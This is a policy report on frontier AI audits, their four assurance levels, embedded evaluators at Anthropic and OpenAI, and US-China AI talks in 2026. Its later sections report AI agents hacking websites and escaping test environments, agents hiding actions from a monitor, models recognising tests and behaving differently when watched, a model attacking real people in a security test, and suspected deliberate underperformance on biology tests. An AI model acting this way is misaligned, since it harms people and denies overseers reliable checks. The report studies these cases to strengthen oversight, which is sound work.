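# International AI Safety Standards and the Use of Audits to Verify US-China Cooperation

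## Audits, standards and the US-China talks on AI

In an AI audit, an independent party with access to non-public information systematically examines whether an AI developer's claims are true and whether the developer meets a standard. A standard is a written, agreed requirement or method against which a product, process or organisation can be checked. Audits are routine in finance and aviation, and the US government has begun to ask for them in frontier AI, the general-purpose systems whose performance is at or close to the best available. It is much less clear whether audits could also help governments trust each other. The US and Chinese governments matter most here. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind at the cutting edge.

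### Evaluation, audit, certification, verification

Writers on AI policy often use these four words interchangeably, which causes trouble when one government asks another for one of them.

An evaluation is any measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic. They gave the model biological, cyber and software tasks, scored the results, and tried to get past its safeguards. An evaluator needs access to the model but little knowledge of how the company is run. Developers also routinely evaluate their own models.

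An audit must be done by an outsider with access to the company's internal workings. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Because that committee is part of the company, its review is not an audit in the sense used here. An audit can include evaluations, but it also covers things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and what managers did with the results. An audit's assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusion deserves, depends on the auditor's access, time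 and methods.

A certification body examines an organisation or product against a named standard and issues a certificate, so that customers and regulators need not examine the evidence themselves. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's management processes, not the safety of any particular model.

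Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true or that a commitment, such as an agreement between states, is being kept. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, American and Russian inspectors travelled to each other's bases, picked a missile and counted the warheads on it.

Verifying a state's conduct is harder than auditing a company. A company such as OpenAI or Alibaba is bound by its contract with the auditor and answers to a government, and managers who hide documents run some risk of punishment. A state has no such authority over it. It can run laboratories that no auditor's contract covers, especially military ones, and it can order a company to keep quiet. If every commercial developer in China passed its audit, Washington would learn a good deal about those developers but very little about what the Chinese military was training. Beijing would have the same problem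 with the Pentagon. Company audits could still supply evidence about a state if the agreement concerned what companies do, such as a promise that no developer will release a model before testing whether it helps with biological weapons. Even then, the other side would need some reason to trust the auditor.

Rivals might want to examine each other's AI for two reasons. The first is that AI can cause harm across borders. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents broke into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in that article, pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure,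 it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The second reason is the fear that a rival will exploit one's own caution. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. If both governments reason this way, neither slows down, even if each would do so alongside the other. Reliable information about the other side's conduct would ease that problem, but it would not restrain a government that simply wants to win, which is what each suspects of the other.

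### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on them at their California summit in November 2023. The two delegations published no joint text. The White House said the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology.

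Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the 2026 diplomacy, presents the Lima statement as the precedent for a broader understanding on military AI two years later. The statement required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to hand the nuclear decision to a machine and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

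### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official contact on AI resumed at presidential level when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had other priorities, opening with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", an invitation to Xi and a headline about deals for American workers. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Accounts of the AI dialogue also differ, with Guo reporting an agreement to hold one, and Lim and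 Kok describing an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise.

The dialogue did not begin until 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue between the two countries and described it as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are an unusual setting for a safety discussion. Bessent and He spend most of their time together on tariffs and trade truces, and CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, not the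 Treasury.

The summit in Washington followed within days. As it closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. On 26 September the two sides issued separate statements that matched in substance. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) lists the AI outcomes as a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. The summit's outcome for the two militaries was firmer, at least on paper. The Chinese foreign ministry said the sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications.

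The two statements use different names for the technology. The Chinese text refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The American text refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would be a real defect in an agreement that required compliance checks, particularly because researchers use "super intelligence" in a much narrower sense.

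A larger gap is that neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. In comments to AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

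Researchers in China and Singapore still thought the channel worth having. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it does not require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, called it a confidence-building measure within easy reach. Such measures are voluntary steps, such as notification or exchange of information, that rivals take to reduce suspicion. Harjani doubted that the two sides would use it well and said it would do little to reduce competition. The record of earlier lines gives some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

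Both governments also stated limits to what they had agreed. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, but within a global system that gives the United Nations the central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

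### Shenzhen and the November round

The official step closest to an audit is one Bessent described on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". American and Chinese officials would explain their evaluation methods to each other, but neither side would see the other's models or results, or inspect its companies. If both governments tested for the same dangers in roughly the same way, they could later compare findings. An auditor from either country would also need some such common method for the other to make sense of a report. So far the plan is an American expectation, and neither government has published a joint commitment to it.

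Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Xinhua report. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it contains no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out.

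On 20 November Bessent described the meeting's most striking result to the broadcaster CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the remarks, in which he also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American public broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control of AI in general and did not mention military systems, as Volný noted. Xi's general statement and Bessent's specific one are compatible and may differ only in emphasis, but a Chinese official could deny the specific version without contradicting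 any written statement from the talks.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but conceded that it has bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Four months earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Taken at face value, Trump's remark about regulation rules out an international body that writes binding rules and sends auditors to enforce them. It would still allow two governments to compare testing methods, as Bessent had proposed nine days before, and perhaps to make a narrow bilateral deal.

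It is not publicly known whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. The Chinese statement of September put it in November, and the White House said "by November". The only specific date comes from UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that both sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the agenda through the trade mechanism. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should take up next, still carried a note that the round was due that month. As of 5 December neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or was delayed. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was not a working session on how to test models, though it could be counted as the November exchange because Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. The silence is weak evidence of a postponement, because China's commerce ministry took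 four days to confirm the September round and more than a week has passed since 27 November.

None of the US-China agreements on AI includes verification. The incident channel can work without it to some extent, because each side decides for itself what to report and can hide an incident by not using the channel. The understanding on military AI needs verification more, because it restricts what each army may do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. According to Volný's report, even the meaning of the rule is unclear, since a commander might satisfy it by approving a whole operation or might have to confirm every strike. Until the two governments settle this, an inspector with complete access to both armies would not know what to look for.

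Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

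## What an AI audit can establish

Auditors have spent much of 2026 inside American AI companies. Their findings, and what the companies stopped them from publishing, give the best idea so far of how much a foreign government could learn from an audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Several of its nearly fifty co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess AI companies, so the paper is partly a young profession's account of what it could do if companies and governments let it.

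### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a contract in which the auditor and the company agree which risks to examine and which claims or standards to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditing as a whole to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Most audits cover much less. When Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI, it settled on four claims, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that hard testing does not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Evidence could contradict any of these, whereas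 a company's assurance that its models are "safe" is too vague to audit.

Next, the auditor needs access to the model, and the kind of access limits the rest of the audit. With black-box access the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would, though the company may also let the auditor switch off safety filters or compare several versions. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of training logs. With white-box access the auditor can examine the model's trained parameters directly. Companies worry about leaks, so they attach conditions. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If a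 company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor then gathers evidence, partly by testing the model with questions the company has never seen, trying to get past the safeguards, and re-running a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the scores match. To find the worst a model could do, the auditor needs a version without safeguards. The auditor also has to establish that the model being tested is the one customers use.

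Documents can matter as much as tests. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on material from an earlier review, for which it had read five unpublished passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews supply information that documents leave out. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety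 research group Nightingale, argues that employees help outsiders see their own blind spots.

In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR said the company's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported that conclusion. A government relying on such an audit would learn about the model and, separately, how far to trust the company's next report.

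Before publication, the company normally gets a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and giving the public a summary that the auditor vouches for as fair. Companies constantly change their models, filters and tools, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when one of them changes materially. Nobody has agreed yet what counts as a material change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviews the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions, takes the simpler approach of dating its findings, 16 February to 16 March.

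### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels. In the table, each level's access includes that of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
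|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through its programming interface, with filters on or off; written company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible; early pilots done |
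| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, compute records, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant member of staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
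| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams; unannounced inspections; tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that the designers never thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

The main difference is between levels 2 and 3. At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At level 2, it draws its own conclusions from direct evidence, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled resemble the rest. Audits at these two levels catch mistakes and carelessness. At levels 3 and 4, auditors also look for deception, so they need complete and continuing access.

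Brundage and colleagues concede that a party who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes were very high. Washington and Beijing regard each other with this kind of suspicion. Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade", meaning that the checking holds up even if the audited party takes every chance to deceive. They drew on the arms control literature for this level, and give US-China cooperation on baseline safety standards as an example of what may need it. They also judged level 4 infeasible when they wrote. Their dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments soon, and they mark both dates as uncertain.

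They also call the cost figures rough. But if the figures are anywhere near right, Level 4 audits of a dozen companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, on top of the research needed to make such audits possible. Two large governments could easily afford that.

Some commitments need less than level 4. Brundage and colleagues tie the choice of level to the consequences of being wrong. Level 2 might satisfy a government that only wanted to know whether a rival's leading company has a real testing programme, but it would not satisfy one that was holding back its own military programme because of the audit's findings.

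### One claim at four levels

Suppose an agreement bars developers from releasing a model before testing whether it helps with biological weapons, and a company reports that it ran the test and its model passed. The company is claiming that the test took place, that it took place before release, that the model it released is the one it tested, and that the score fell below the danger threshold. Because a low score counts as a pass, a model that could answer the dangerous questions but for some reason didn't would pass, just like a model that couldn't answer them.

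At level 1 the auditor spends a few weeks putting its own biology questions to the model, with the filters on and then off, and reads the company's report. If the model readily gives dangerous instructions, the company's claim fails. If it doesn't, the auditor can say that standard methods brought out nothing dangerous in the time available. The auditor has little more than a signed statement to show whether and when the company ran its own test. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is examining the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. That review is similar to a level 1 audit, with more reading and perhaps less testing.

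At level 2, with several months, the auditor can re-run a sample of the company's biology tests and compare the scores, read the release checklist and dated logs, and interview the people who approved the release. It can also compare statistical signatures of the tested and public models. If the company ran a test six times and reported only the most reassuring result, the auditor has a good chance of finding out. It would probably not find an undisclosed version of the model made for a single customer without the biology filters.

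A level 3 auditor is on site when managers decide on the release and can read their messages about it. The auditor can also check the training data to see whether the company taught the model to fail the test questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. The auditor's record of how the company uses its computing power would probably reveal a large sibling model that the company had not tested. The company could still fool the auditor by corrupting the monitoring system or colluding with others.

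At level 4 the auditors assume that the company may be forging its records, perhaps with expert help. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect without notice, hardware and cryptographic checks make the records hard to fake, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. These measures ought to detect even a short, secret training run that restored the model's biological knowledge after the test. As the levels are defined, only level 4 could let a foreign government accept the claim while suspecting that the company and its home government had tried to fake it.

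An audit can verify a test result without establishing that the test was good. If the questions came from a textbook, but the real danger was the model's patient help with laboratory work, a level 4 audit would confirm with near certainty that the model had passed a test that didn't measure the danger. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but they note that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

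### Correct findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The most important limit for governments is called portfolio blindness. A company runs many models at once, including internal research versions and special versions for particular customers, and an audit of the public flagship doesn't cover the rest. The gap can be wide. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR's report on the company appeared on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had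 reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A favourable audit of a public Claude model would have been accurate but would have left out the systems that matter most for the company's speed and, possibly, for its risks.

Configuration drift can make an audit out of date even if the model stays the same. The company may loosen a filter, connect a new tool or change which customers reach which version. The summer pilot at OpenAI ran into this problem. METR and Redwood examined the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding that system. OpenAI later told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published.

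A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm as an agent by combining many small steps that are each harmless. Good controls can contain a worrying model, but safety then depends on those controls. METR and Redwood found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

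Even if a company guards its public service well, its training systems may be poorly protected. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect there are many more cases the public doesn't know about.

One proposal is to audit the whole company, meaning its models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. That helps within one company, but not with a country's military laboratories.

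### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have let outsiders test unreleased models for years. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outside groups measured deception, offensive hacking and the feasibility of the model's plans for laboratory work, among other things. Such testing is roughly level 1. In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers went further and let assessors work on site.

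On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Under the terms Reuters reported, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio and other evaluators work under tighter terms.

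On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this looks like level 2 with some features of level 3. METR can see a great deal and publish bad news. But a level 3 auditor could examine anything, including the architecture, and would work alongside other accredited auditors under an oversight body that read the unredacted reports. No such body exists, and Anthropic chose its auditor. METR does meet one level 3 requirement, that its funding come from somewhere other than the audited company. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

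OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the agreement behind the end-of-year deadline for auditors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot in which Transluce's staff review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models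 during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

The restrictions have drawn most of the criticism. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, though it cannot redact Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal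 messages. Transluce's contract creates portfolio blindness by barring it from publicly disclosing its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and the critics are right that the company hasn't provided it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. All of that may be true, but the more serious shortcoming, which thezvi pointed out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has given its assessors some level 2 access, but for questions so narrow that the answers will reveal little about the company as a whole.

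Before the embedded team started, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned this from testing Claude. Anthropic let METR publish these findings while preparing to sell shares to the public, though redactions meant that readers learned less than METR did.

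METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report, published a broad summary and had no right to disclose the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it applies most strongly to Chinese developers, whose government might one day want to read the report. An official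 in Beijing would have to accept METR's conclusion on trust.

Auditors also run short of people and time. When METR and one outside researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, they had a total of six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Models that suspect a test

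Auditors at every level rely on tests, which are useful only if the model behaves in them roughly as it does elsewhere. That is becoming harder to assume. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models before release, published new findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, says AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

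Anthropic's figure for the same model is lower, at 43%, because it measures something stricter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that earlier models scored between 32% and 36%, and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is a good one, because an auditor who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it.

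OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is after respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. On that measure, contrary to what one might expect, the tests made the models look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, even though the absolute scores differed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another OpenAI study, which compared how often six models voiced a suspicion of being tested. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. The models could often tell the test from real use, though they also raised false alarms.

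In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. They studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A bad result is therefore still evidence of a problem, even if it's a poor guide to how often the problem would occur. Good results lose more of their value, because an auditor can't easily tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised the test.

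AISI's results also weaken the case for the obvious remedy, reading the model's written reasoning. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure somewhat overstates the threat, because it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and because the testers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's technical report on these findings, concludes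 that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. Level 3 audits depend on continuous automated monitoring, so they would have the same weakness.

More text doesn't always help an automated monitor either. In a security simulation that Exame describes, one OpenAI model reviewing another missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why. It also asked AISI to temporarily process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If the American and Chinese governments exchanged testing methods, as Bessent has proposed, they would need comparable results. But a test doesn't measure quite the same thing in two models if one recognises the test more readily than the other.

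Biological tests pose a particular difficulty because the company hopes its model will do badly. The most recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on some of the biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose, but admits that this comes more from general unease than from the scores. Nobody has shown that it did. A level 2 auditor could investigate by removing the model's refusals and examining its internal activity during the test, while a level 1 auditor would have only its answers. So a company that ran its biological-weapons test honestly, before release and on the right model, could still report a false pass, and an auditor who spent three weeks asking similar questions would probably confirm it.

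## The American, Chinese, European and ISO rules an auditor would check against

The auditor in that example knew exactly what the company had promised. An auditor of a real developer starts from the rules that apply where the developer works. Those rules differ from place to place in which dangers they focus on, which companies they bind, who does the checking, who reads the result and what happens to a company that fails. An American auditor and a Chinese one could both examine the same model competently and look for different things.

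### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outsider then carries out an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

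The Accord covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits the companies to ensuring their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this last commitment followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had got beyond their test environments. The signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

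The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord, including the promise to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The job is to find out whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which an evaluator could not do by testing only the model. The White House's December statement, as CNA relayed it, gives the auditor the vaguer task of monitoring "model safety".

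The Accord also contains no danger threshold or required test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Until they set them, six auditors could each check something different and all report that the controls work.

The timetable is also odd. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must publish a roadmap for their technical controls by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls. An auditor hired by the December deadline may therefore have little to audit against for a month, and has no deadline for finishing the audit.

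The results go to the company's board, and the company does not have to show them to the government or the public. A company that fails its audit faces no penalty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino reported. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now its main value is that executives of six rival companies have publicly accepted outside assessment, which no federal law required.

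### CAISSI and the unpublished framework

The government also has its own testers at CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", but its main work stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It evaluates models, writes guidance, develops voluntary standards with industry and is the companies' main contact in government.

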